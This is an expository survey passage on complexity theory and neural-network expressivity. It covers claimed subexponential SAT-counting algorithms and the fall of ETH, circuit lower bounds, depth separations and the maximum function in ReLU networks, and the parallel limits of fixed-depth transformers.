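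Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. They work for clauses of any fixed length $k$, so they also refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH is the hypothesis that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a clause length $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$. The new running time is below this for every $k$ once $n$ is large enough. Szeider points out that lower bounds that assume SETH therefore also rest on a false assumption. The two refutations affect some bounds on computing attention and on training networks. A related hypothesis for clauses of unlimited length is still open.

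Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. The formula "($x_1$ or $x_2$) and ($x_2$ or $x_3$)" has five satisfying assignments. We can't count the two clauses separately because they share $x_2$, so we replace $x_2$ in the second clause with the mixture $(1-T)x_2 + Tx_3$, where $T$ is an adjustable number. Each clause gets a score that is 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't, written as a polynomial so that it also accepts mixtures. Summing the product of the two scores over all eight assignments gives $5 - 2T$.

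At $T = 1$ the second clause contains only $x_3$, so the two clauses no longer share a variable and the total is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The total is a straight line in $T$, so this value and the slope of −2 give the count at $T = 0$, which is 5. For large formulas the total is a polynomial of higher degree, and the algorithm needs its value and rates of change at several such points. OpenAI's proof balances the amount of computation this takes against the size of the separate pieces.

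Anthropic's method turns the count into a sum over all settings of the links in a network of $K$ tables, with a link between every pair. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how each level of a recursion squares $K$ and multiplies the exponent of the running time by a constant factor less than 1. The construction can approach a factor of $1/\sqrt{2}$. Squaring $K$ doubles its logarithm, so with that factor the exponent shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log K}$, which leads to the $\sqrt{\log n}$ in the running time.

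The savings grow very slowly. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the exponent for $n = 2^{10000}$ would be only about 7.5 times smaller than $n$. The actual constants are much worse. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin calculates that Anthropic's original bound beats the best earlier algorithms only above about $2^{33858}$ clauses. His improvements lower this threshold to $2^{420}$, still far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe. For general 3-SAT, he estimates that the threshold after the improvements is $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables.

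OpenAI's other method, which gives its best bound, is exhaustive search until a formula reaches Szeider's figure of $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. But Dias and Lima find that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, its proof guarantees no gain over exhaustive search until that number exceeds $2^{10^9}$. Better constants alone will not make these methods practical. Majdoddin proves that, under a simplified model of the running time, no algorithm using the same kind of recursion as Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

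### The Satisfiability Hypothesis as a replacement

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an assumption Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. It holds that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length $L$ in time $O(2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}})$. The new algorithms are consistent with it, since $n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ eventually exceeds $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for every fixed $\varepsilon$. Brunner and colleagues prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to "Weak ETH", which makes the same claim for 3-SAT with the number of variables in place of $L$.

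Many conditional lower bounds survive with a slightly smaller exponent. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns 3-SAT formulas of size $s$ into instances of another problem of size about $s^b$. An algorithm for that problem with running time $2^{O(L^{1/b-\varepsilon})}$ would then solve 3-SAT too quickly, so the hypothesis rules it out. For example, the reduction to finding a closed tour through all the vertices of a planar graph squares the size, so the exponent is close to $\sqrt{n}$:

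| Problem | Ruled out under ETH | Ruled out under the Satisfiability Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring $n$ vertices with three colours | $2^{o(n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |
| Planar tour through $n$ vertices | $2^{o(\sqrt{n})}$ | $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$ |
| Clique with one vertex from each row of a $k \times k$ grid | $2^{o(k\log k)}$ | $2^{O(k^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |

As the last row shows, the new hypothesis does not separate $k \log k$ from $k$ in an exponent, so results that depended on the logarithm need another assumption.

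### How a faster algorithm proves a lower bound

The algorithms that removed so many conditional lower bounds also led to an unconditional one. Ryan Williams had developed a general method for deriving circuit lower bounds from faster ways of analysing circuits. OpenAI applied this method to its own counting algorithm and obtained a function in E^NP that needs on the order of $m\sqrt{\log m}$ two-input gates for infinitely many input lengths $m$. E^NP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time $2^{O(m)}$ if it can get immediate answers to questions in NP.

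Wu and Wang (2026) set out the argument in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*. It concerns nondeterministic algorithms, which can guess a solution but must then check it.

1. A known theorem provides a yes-or-no question about each number $n$ that a nondeterministic algorithm can answer in $2^n$ steps but none can answer in $2^{n/2}$.
2. For each $n$, a reduction turns the question into a 3-SAT formula with about $2^n$ clauses, up to a polynomial factor. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the answer is yes. It is too long to write out in the time available, but a circuit of $O(n)$ gates can produce any clause from its number.
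3. The hard function takes the number of a variable, written with $m$ bits, and outputs that variable's value in the first satisfying assignment. Here $m$ is a fixed multiple of $n$. An algorithm can find the values one by one by asking whether each partial assignment extends to a complete one, so the function is in E^NP.
4. Suppose a circuit with $s$ gates computes this function. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess the circuit and connect three copies of it, one for each variable in a clause, to the circuit that produces the clauses. The combined circuit takes a clause number and outputs 1 if the guessed assignment violates that clause.
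5. The algorithm counts the violated clauses and answers yes if there are none. This amounts to counting the satisfying assignments of a formula with $O(s+n)$ variables and clauses, which takes $2^{O(s/\sqrt{\log s})}$ steps, up to a polynomial factor, when $s$ is at least of order $n$.

If $s$ were smaller than $cn\sqrt{\log n}$ for a small enough constant $c$, the whole procedure would take fewer than $2^{n/2}$ steps, which the first step of the proof rules out. Checking the clauses one at a time would take at least about $2^n$ steps and give no contradiction, so the proof depends on counting faster than exhaustive search. The algorithm starts to help only at huge input sizes, but this doesn't affect the proof because the algorithm never has to be run.

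The bound is only slightly above linear, since $\sqrt{\log_2 m}$ reaches 10 only when $m = 2^{100}$. Wu and Wang show that the same bound holds if the circuit also includes some more powerful gates, namely up to $\epsilon m$ parity gates and about $\epsilon m/\log_2 m$ other gates whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. These gates can have any number of inputs, and they include threshold units with equal weights.

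## What depth saves

ReLU networks that output real numbers are easier to analyse than threshold circuits. For some functions, a shallow ReLU network provably needs exponentially more units than a deep one. Papers on this subject usually count the output as a layer, so a network of "depth three" has two hidden layers.

### Folding a line with the tent map

The simplest example has a single input. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, uses the tent map, which takes two ReLU units:

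$$T(z) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - \tfrac12).$$

For $z$ between 0 and 1/2, only the first unit is active, and $T$ rises from 0 to 1. Above 1/2, the second unit changes the slope from 2 to −2, so $T$ falls back to 0 at $z = 1$.

The output then goes into a second copy of the same two units. As $z$ goes from 0 to 1/2, $T(z)$ rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy traces a complete tent. As $z$ goes from 1/2 to 1, $T(z)$ falls back to 0, and the second copy traces another tent. Each further copy doubles the number of tents, so ten copies produce a sawtooth with 1,024 straight pieces, using only 20 ReLU units.

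In a network with one hidden layer, each unit can bend the output at only one point on the line. A network with $w$ units therefore produces at most $w+1$ pieces, so it needs at least 1,023 units to compute the same sawtooth.

For depths in between, we can count the pieces layer by layer. A unit in a later layer receives a function that is straight on each existing piece, so it can add at most one bend to each of them. A layer of $m$ units therefore multiplies the number of pieces by at most $m+1$. Telgarsky's first paper on the subject, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), already contained this principle: adding functions adds their pieces, while composing them multiplies the pieces. A hundred tent maps in a row use 200 units and produce $2^{100}$ pieces. Networks with fewer hidden layers need at least this many units in each:

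| Hidden layers | Units per layer, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 5 | 1,048,575 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 31 |

The sawtooth also shows the advantage of layers that pass on a number instead of a bit. The sawtooth from ten tent maps alternates between 0 and 1 at the multiples of 1/1,024, giving 1,025 points on a line with alternating labels. A width-one chain of threshold units needs 513 units to classify these points, while a ReLU network can do it with 20 units and a final threshold.

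Counting pieces rules out exact computation, but a shallow network might still approximate the sawtooth closely. To rule this out, Telgarsky counts how often each function crosses the value 1/2. Wherever the shallow network's output stays on one side of 1/2 for a long stretch, the sawtooth keeps crossing and spends about half the stretch on the other side.

His general theorem holds for every whole number $k \ge 1$ and any number of inputs. A ReLU network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units computes a function that no ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units approximates with an average error below 1/64 on the unit cube. (His version of the tent map includes a third ReLU, which only removes negative values outside the interval from 0 to 1.) For $k = 20$, the deep network has 24,012 units, while a network with at most 20 layers needs more than a million to get below the same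 error. For $k$ up to 12, the deep network itself has more than $2^k$ units, so the theorem doesn't prove any saving in units. Sums of decision trees need more than $2^{k^3}$ nodes in total.

Few functions benefit from depth this much. Telgarsky also proved that if we label on the order of $k^9$ points at random, then with high probability even his deep networks mislabel at least a quarter of them, whatever weights the networks have.

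### One hidden layer against two

Telgarsky's theorem compares networks of $k$ layers with networks of about $k^3$, but a single extra layer can make an exponential difference when there are many inputs. Eldan and Shamir (2015) showed this in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, using a function of $d$ inputs that depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin.

A network with two hidden layers and a width of order $d^{19/4}$ can compute such a function. The first layer approximates the square of each input, the squares add up to the squared distance, and the second layer applies a function of that number. With one hidden layer, the width must grow exponentially in $d$, for almost any activation function and for weights of any size.

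The proof breaks functions into waves and represents each wave as a point, whose direction from the origin is the wave's direction and whose distance is its frequency. A hidden unit varies only in the direction of its weight vector, so all its waves lie along one line. The error is an average over the input distribution, which Eldan and Shamir choose so that it thickens each line into a tube of fixed radius. A network with $k$ units can therefore only produce waves inside $k$ tubes. Far from the origin, these tubes cover at most a fraction of about $k e^{-d}$ of all directions. The target has many high-frequency waves, spread evenly over all directions, so most lie outside the tubes unless $k$ is exponentially large.

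The distribution is artificial. Its density extends over the whole space and oscillates, because it is the square of a function whose Fourier transform is constant on a ball and zero outside it. The target is artificial too, but *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) extends the result to a natural classifier, which outputs 1 if a point is inside a given ball. If small networks with one hidden layer could approximate such classifiers, combining several of them would approximate Eldan and Shamir's function. A network with two hidden layers can approximate the ball classifier to an error of $\delta$ with a width of order only $d^2/\delta$.

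Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, gave a shorter proof for a simpler distribution. The input is a pair of vectors $x$ and $x'$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, both drawn uniformly at random, and the target is $\sin(\pi d^3\, x \cdot x')$. Two hidden layers can again compute it in stages. For vectors of length 1,

$$x \cdot x' = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{(x_i + x_i')^2}{2} - 1,$$

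so the first layer approximates squares and the second applies the sine. The width is at most $16\pi d^5/\varepsilon$ for an error of $\varepsilon$.

With one hidden layer, each unit depends on the two vectors only through a weighted sum of each vector's coordinates. Daniely splits the target into polynomials in $x \cdot x'$ of different degrees. The sine oscillates so fast that a substantial part of it has degree $d^2$ or more, and a single unit has almost no correlation with any of these high-degree parts. In ten dimensions, for example, the correlation with the part of degree 100 is at most about 1 in 820,000. Large weights could make up for weak correlations, so Daniely limits all weights to $2^d$. The network then needs $2^{\Omega(d \log d)}$ units, which grows faster than exponentially in $d$.

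Both targets become steeper as $d$ grows, so they don't show whether depth matters only for very steep functions. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2024) settled this with a target whose slope stays bounded as $d$ grows, on inputs within distance 1 of the origin. A network with one hidden layer still needs vastly more units than a network with two to reach a fixed accuracy on this target.

No such theorem separates, say, five layers from six, and *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) gives a reason. For a broad class of input distributions, including Telgarsky's and Daniely's, proving a separation between constant depths above four would also solve open problems about threshold circuits.

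### Exchanging width for depth

Reducing depth can thus require exponentially more units, but reducing width never does. *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* shows that a narrow network can approximate any wide one of $L$ layers with about $L$ times as many parameters. The narrow network can match the wide one as closely as we like on all but a tiny share of inputs. If the wide network has $d$ inputs and $n$ units per layer, the narrow one has a width of $5d$ or 10, whichever is larger, and about $n^2L^2$ parameters, times a logarithmic factor.

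The construction uses the same kind of packing as Park and colleagues' encoder, but applies it to the outputs of every layer and then simulates the next layer one unit at a time. For each unit, the narrow network reads the stored values one after another, multiplies them by the unit's weights and adds the results.

If $z$ is $0.b_1b_2b_3\ldots$ in binary, the tent map $T(z)$ is $0.b_2b_3\ldots$ when $b_1$ is 0, and 1 minus that number when $b_1$ is 1. For example, $T$ turns 0.1011 into 1 − 0.011 = 0.101. Each further tent map brings the next digit or its complement to the front, so the network can extract the digits of a long number with a few units per layer.

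The extra factor of $L$ comes from rounding. A small error in one layer can grow in each later layer by a factor of about $n$ times the largest weight, so the number of digits needed to store each value is proportional to $L$.

A wide network with 20 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 units has about 10 million parameters. The narrow replacement is 100 units wide and has on the order of 100 million parameters, ignoring the logarithmic factor. But it also has on the order of 100 million layers, which it must compute one after another. An exact version of the construction needs width proportional to $d + L$ and depth of order $n^{L-1}$.

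### A product that needs depth

Telgarsky's argument relies on counting pieces along a line, so it doesn't apply directly when the inputs are bits. Krishnan and Mossel found a different argument that works for bits at every depth. In their function, each bit $x_i$ selects one of two nonnegative factors, $\theta_i(0)$ or $\theta_i(1)$, and the output is the product of the selected factors. For example, if $\theta_i(0) = 1$ and $\theta_i(1) = \sqrt{p_i}$, where $p_i$ is the $i$th prime, the input 101 gives $\sqrt2 \cdot 1 \cdot \sqrt5 = \sqrt{10}$.

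A deep network multiplies in one factor per layer. It starts with $a_1 = 1$ and computes

$$a_{i+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i(0)\,a_i - M x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i(1)\,a_i - M(1-x_i)).$$

The large constant $M$ turns off one of the two units, much as the latch weight in Rojas's chain overrides a test. If $x_i$ is 0, the second unit is off and the first outputs $\theta_i(0)\,a_i$. If $x_i$ is 1, the first unit is off and the second outputs $\theta_i(1)\,a_i$. The network has depth $n+1$ and two units per hidden layer, and a skip connection brings each bit to its layer.

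Krishnan and Mossel prove the lower bound by counting paths. A path starts at an input bit or a constant and passes through one unit in each layer until it reaches the output. The path's product is all the weights along it multiplied together. For a given input, the network's output is the sum of the products of the paths that start at a 1 and pass only through active units. The input determines which paths count but doesn't change their products. A network of width $w$ and depth $d$ has on the order of $w^d$ paths, so every output is a sum of numbers drawn from the same set of about $w^d$ products.

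This limits how many independent outputs the network can have, where numbers are independent if none is a sum of rational multiples of the others. For example, 1, $\sqrt2$, $\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt6$ are independent. Among sums of rational multiples of $m$ given numbers, at most $m$ can be independent. By a theorem in number theory, the $2^n$ possible values of the product are independent, so $w^d$ must be at least of order $2^n$.

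For 100 bits, the deep network has 101 layers. Ignoring constant factors, a network of depth 10 needs a width of about 1,000, and one of depth 5 needs about a million. To keep the width polynomial in $n$, the depth must be at least of order $n/\log n$. These bounds hold for any real weights, so using more precise weights doesn't reduce the width needed.

The argument fails if we round the output. Rounded numbers are rational, and any two nonzero rational numbers are rational multiples of each other, so no two rounded numbers are linearly independent over the rationals.

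Rounding also makes the function easy for shallow circuits, because they can add logarithms instead of multiplying. For the input 101, the logarithms of the factors are 0.3466, 0 and 0.8047. Their sum is 1.1513, and its exponential is 3.162, or $\sqrt{10}$ to three decimal places. Constant-depth threshold circuits of size polynomial in $n$ and $N$ can carry out these steps and produce the first $N$ binary digits. The separation therefore depends on getting infinitely many digits right, which no physical computer does.

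A yes-or-no output has only the values 0 and 1, so counting independent values doesn't help there either. Proving by any other method that an explicit classifier needs superpolynomial width at every constant depth would solve an open problem, because the classifier would lie outside TC0, as described earlier. This is true even if the lower bound covers only networks whose weights have polynomially many bits.

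### The maximum of n numbers

If width is unlimited, any function of $n$ inputs that a ReLU network can compute needs no more layers than the maximum of $n+1$ numbers. Every ReLU network computes a continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces. Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun showed in 2005 that every such function is a sum of terms, each of which is plus or minus the maximum of $n+1$ weighted sums of the inputs, each with a constant added. A network can compute these terms in parallel, so extra terms don't require extra layers.

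The obvious way to find the largest of $n$ numbers is to compare them in pairs, keep the larger of each pair, and repeat. Each round takes one hidden layer, with three ReLU units per pair, using the same identity as Hanin and Sellke's construction. Each round also halves how many numbers remain, so $\log_2 n$ hidden layers, rounded up, are enough. Hertrich, Basu and colleagues conjectured in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) that no network can do it with fewer.

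Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues disproved this in *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025). They found a network that computes the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where a tournament needs three. They then built on it to show that $\lceil \log_3(n-2) \rceil + 1$ hidden layers are enough for $n$ numbers.

In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) used a computer search to reach twelve numbers with two hidden layers. The search combined units that each take the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima. The maximum doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, so it was enough to find a combination that is correct on sorted lists. There the larger of two numbers is simply the later one, which reduces the problem to a system of linear equations that a computer can solve exactly. The table gives the most numbers each method can handle:

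| Hidden layers | Tournament | 2025 construction | July 2026 construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

Three months later, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, proved that two hidden layers are enough for any $n$, and can therefore compute every function that any ReLU network can. Anirbit Mukherjee and Amitabh Basu had already shown that one hidden layer is not enough, because it cannot compute the maximum of three numbers.

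The proof represents each maximum of several weighted sums as the polytope whose corners are the lists of weights. For example, $\max(0, x_1, x_2)$ corresponds to the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The function's value at $x$ is the largest value of $p \cdot x$ over all points $p$ in the polytope. The maximum of $n$ numbers corresponds to a simplex, which generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron to $n$ corners. Two hidden layers can compute the function for any pyramid whose base is a parallelepiped (a slanted box). The first layer computes the function for the base as a sum of pairwise maxima, and the second takes the maximum of this sum and the term for the tip.

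Cutting a polytope into pieces requires no extra layers, because the values for the pieces can be added and subtracted. For example, the interval from 0 to 3 is the union of the intervals from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3, which overlap between 1 and 2. At $x = 1$, the value for each interval is its right end, so adding the values for the two pieces and subtracting the value for the overlap gives 2 + 3 − 2 = 3. Brunck and colleagues show that $n!$ copies of the simplex equal a sum of these pyramids, some with a minus sign, plus polytopes of lower dimension. The lower-dimensional polytopes correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, which, by induction, two hidden layers can already compute.

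They developed this version of the proof with Claude Opus 5.5, which suggested the specific pyramids after working through small cases. The same model then produced a computer-checked version with little human help.

This construction divides by $n!$, so its weights are fractions that take many digits to write. Earlier lower bounds show that some division of this kind is unavoidable. Christian Haase, Hertrich and Georg Loho proved the original conjecture for integer weights, and Gennadiy Averkov and colleagues proved a lower bound of $\log_3 n$ hidden layers for weights with finitely many decimal places. To compute the maximum of 1,000 numbers, a network needs ten hidden layers with integer weights, at least seven with finite decimals, and two with arbitrary fractions.

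Two hidden layers may also need far more units than a deeper network. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) simplifies the construction and gives exact widths. For five numbers, the network has 16 units in the first hidden layer and 9,702 in the second. For ten numbers, the second layer has about 1.25 trillion units, while a tournament needs 31 units in total across four hidden layers.

A better network with two hidden layers may exist, but *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) proves that its width must be at least about $n^2/8$. With three hidden layers, the lower bound falls to $0.1\,n^{4/3}$, and it continues to fall as depth increases. For 65,536 numbers, the lower bounds are about 537 million units for two hidden layers and 264,000 for three. A tournament has 16 hidden layers, and the widest has 98,304 units.

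Safran's proof removes one layer at a time. If the first hidden layer is too narrow, a theorem about graphs guarantees that there is a group of inputs for which every first-layer unit depends on at least one input outside the group. Making the inputs outside the group extremely negative then fixes which of these units are active, whatever the values in the group. The first layer now only computes weighted sums, so the next layer can absorb it. This leaves a shallower network that computes the maximum of the group. Repeating the step eventually gives a network that computes the maximum of three numbers with one hidden layer, which is impossible.

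Safran's lower bound is $n^2$ and Zimmermann's construction gives an upper bound of $2^{O(n\log n)}$, so nobody knows yet whether the second hidden layer must be exponentially wide.

### How many pieces ordinary networks have

The sawtooth requires carefully chosen weights, whereas training usually starts from random ones. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Boris Hanin and David Rolnick found that networks with such random weights have, on average, a number of pieces along a line proportional to their number of units, regardless of depth. A random network with 20 units therefore has on the order of 20 pieces, far fewer than the sawtooth's 1,024.

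Hanin and Rolnick's second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), covers networks with more inputs and counts their activation regions. An activation region is an area of the input space where the same units are active, so the network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. For a network with $N$ units and $n$ inputs, where $N \ge n$, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most $(TN)^n/n!$, where $T$ is a constant that depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the units' biases. The bound has the same form for every depth.

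Hanin and Rolnick then trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. For a network with $N$ units in total, the count started at about $N^2/2$ and changed little over 20 passes through the data. Three layers of 20 units therefore give about 1,800 regions, almost the same as the 1,831 that a single layer of 60 units produces in a plane. Each layer of 20 units can divide a region into at most 211 parts, so the limit for three layers is about 9.4 million. Even when they trained networks to memorise random labels, where more regions would help, the count stayed close to its starting value.

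For a network to have many regions, the sum in a typical unit must cross zero many times as the input changes, switching the unit on and off. This takes either large gradients or precise coordination between layers. Lowering the tents in the sawtooth shows how easily this coordination fails. If each layer computes $aT$ instead of $T$, with $a$ at most 1/2, its output never exceeds 1/2, so the next layer uses only the rising half of its tent. For any $L$, the composition of $L$ layers is then a single tent of height $a(2a)^{L-1}$.

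*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures the size of a network by a norm of its weights instead of its number of units. At every depth, the size needed to represent the sawtooth then grows exponentially with the number of tent maps, so depth brings little or no benefit for this function by this measure.

According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), Hanna Tseran and Guido Montúfar obtained similar averages in 2021 for maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) instead constrains the weights so that the number of regions is exponential at initialization and throughout training.

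Depth can save units even when a function has few pieces. The maximum of $n$ numbers has only $n$ pieces and is never steep, yet Safran's bound shows that a network with two hidden layers needs far more units to compute it than a tournament does.

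## The time it takes to evaluate a network

A deep network can need fewer units than a shallow one, but its layers must run one after another, so its running time depends on both total work and waiting time. The total work $W$ is the number of elementary operations, which grows with the number of connections and the precision of the weights. The waiting time $D$ is the length of the longest sequence of operations in which each depends on the result of the previous one, and it grows with depth.

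Richard Brent showed in 1974 that $p$ processors can finish a computation in at most about $W/p + D$ steps, where $W$ is the total number of operations and $D$ is the length of the longest sequence of operations that must run one after another. If a network has $W$ equal to a billion and $D$ equal to 1,000, a million processors can finish within 2,000 steps, but no number of processors can finish in fewer than 1,000.

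Counting connections understates the work when the weights have many digits, because multiplying two $B$-digit numbers by the school method takes about $B^2$ steps. For a million points, the memorising network described earlier, with about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, needs roughly 1,000 parameters of 1,000 digits each. Evaluating it takes only about 1,000 multiplications, but each one takes around a million single-digit steps.

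A ReLU network with polynomially many units and polynomially many digits per weight runs in polynomial time, because multiplying by a $B$-digit weight adds only about $B$ digits to a value in each layer. The activation function $z^2$ would instead double the number of digits in each layer, making values about a quadrillion times longer after 50 layers. Threshold units on $n$ bits never need integer weights of more than about $n \log n$ digits, so for them only the number of units matters. A network is therefore slow to evaluate only if it has too many units, too many digits or too many steps in sequence.

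### A chain and a wide network for the same test

Two networks for the polytope test can have the same number of units and connections but different numbers of layers. For a polytope with $k$ faces, Rojas's chain has $k$ face units and an inverter. The usual wide network puts the $k$ face units in one hidden layer, and its output unit fires if none of the face units fires. With 784 inputs and 1,000 faces, both networks have 1,001 units and 785,000 connections, but the chain has 1,001 layers and the wide network has two.

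A parallel machine can evaluate the chain much faster than one unit at a time. A unit's weighted sum of the inputs doesn't depend on the previous bit, so the machine can compute all these sums in advance. For a given input, each unit then copies the incoming bit, inverts it, or replaces it with 0 or with 1. Two neighbouring units together also have one of these four effects. The machine can therefore combine the units in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds for 1,000 units.

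The earlier three-unit chain for five points on a line is an example. On input 4, the first unit outputs 1, the second outputs 0 whatever it receives, and the third copies what it receives. The machine can combine the second and third units into "output 0" without using the first unit's output.

This works for every width-one chain. It also works if the layers pass on a few bits instead of one, but describing a layer that passes on $w$ bits takes a table of $2^w$ entries. That is about a million entries for $w = 20$ and more than $10^{300}$ for $w = 1{,}000$.

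A program running on one processor can save time by stopping once one unit has fired. Rojas points out that the remaining tests are then unnecessary, though the chain carries them out anyway. If a point fails $m$ of the $k$ tests and the program runs them in random order, it needs $(k+1)/(m+1)$ tests on average. With 1,000 faces, that is about 10 tests for a point that fails 100 of them and about 500 for a point that fails only one. A point inside the polytope always needs all 1,000, so stopping early doesn't improve the worst case.

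Stopping early saves time when most inputs are easy to reject. Paul Viola and Michael Jones used early stopping in a face detector in 2001. The detector had 38 stages with more than 6,000 image features in total, but it computed only about ten features per image window on average, because most windows contain nothing like a face. To stop early on a chain that represents a general decision list, the program has to start with the last unit, which corresponds to the first rule.

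### The circuit value problem

Nobody knows a shortcut of this kind for deep networks with wide layers, and there is good reason to think none exists. The circuit value problem is to compute the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, given a description of the circuit and its input bits. One processor can do this easily by working through the gates in order.

Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that the problem is P-complete, meaning that it is in P and every problem in P reduces to it by a reduction that is easy to parallelise. The idea is to write out a computation as a circuit. At each step of the computation, a fixed rule updates each memory cell using only a few other cells. A small group of gates can apply that rule, so a circuit with about $T$ layers can reproduce a run of $T$ steps.

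The class NC contains the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning at most a fixed power of $\log n$. If the circuit value problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too. The same is true of evaluating threshold networks with no limit on depth, since threshold units can compute AND, OR and NOT. Most researchers believe that NC and P differ, but nobody has proved it.

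### Transformers of fixed depth

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is designed to keep the waiting time short. Its input is a sequence of $n$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from the other tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. Each layer handles all tokens at the same time, and the number of layers does not depend on the input's length.

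Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers are in TC0 if their numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. A number of this size can identify any position in the input (11 bits for 2,048 tokens), but it cannot encode the whole of a long input. Threshold circuits of constant depth can add, multiply and divide such numbers, so a circuit of this kind can replace each layer, and the total depth stays constant because the number of layers is fixed.

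These circuits are also uniform, meaning that one algorithm can write out the circuit for any input length using very little memory. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

If uniform TC0 is smaller than P, no such transformer can solve every instance of a P-complete problem. These problems include the circuit value problem and deciding whether a list of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" leads to a contradiction. In a long derivation, each step may depend on the conclusion of the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal did construct a transformer that correctly evaluates any constant-depth threshold circuit described in its input, but it cannot follow circuits that get deeper as the input gets longer.

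The theorem concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still solve short instances of the same problems. It also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, since each output adds a sequential step. But *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that logarithmically many such steps are not enough to solve problems outside TC0, because a circuit can check all the possible transcripts in parallel.

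In 2025 the same two researchers studied transformers whose number of layers grows with the input length $n$. With on the order of $\log n$ layers, a transformer can recognise any regular language, a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. Each symbol defines a map from states to states, and neighbouring maps can be combined in pairs, like the units of the width-one chain. Such a transformer can also decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. Under standard conjectures, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do neither in general.

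Padding adds blank tokens to the input as extra working space. For an idealised form of attention that averages only over the highest-scoring tokens, transformers with polynomial padding and fixed depth compute exactly the functions in uniform TC0. If the model also repeats its layers a polylogarithmic number of times, it computes exactly the functions in uniform NC. Padding adds work that the hardware can do in parallel, so padding alone can't replace depth. Even with both padding and repeated layers, the model can't solve P-complete problems unless NC equals P.

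### The serial scaling hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that progress on many important tasks requires more sequential computation, not only more parallel computation. They call a problem inherently serial if it is outside NC, meaning that no threshold circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth solve it. Their examples are cellular automata, the motion of many interacting bodies, sequential decision problems and mathematical question answering. They assume that NC and P differ.

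A step-by-step procedure doesn't always add useful depth. A diffusion model, for example, generates its output by refining random noise over many steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network used in each step is in TC0, the whole model is also in TC0, however many steps it takes.

Cellular automata show both the strength of the hypothesis and a difficulty with it. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at once, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting a cell's later state under Rule 110 is P-complete. Rule 90, under which each cell becomes the XOR of its two neighbours, looks just as sequential. But after $2^k$ steps, each cell is the XOR of the starting values of the two cells $2^k$ places to either side. Since 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six rounds are enough to compute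 1,000 steps. So a step-by-step definition is not evidence that a problem is inherently serial.

Rule 110 can be simulated several steps at a time, so Liu and colleagues also go too far when they write that it has to be simulated one step at a time, without shortcuts. A cell's state after ten steps depends on only 21 cells, so a table with about two million entries gives that state in one look-up. P-completeness makes it unlikely that $n$ steps can be reduced to a power of $\log n$, but it doesn't rule out smaller savings like this one.

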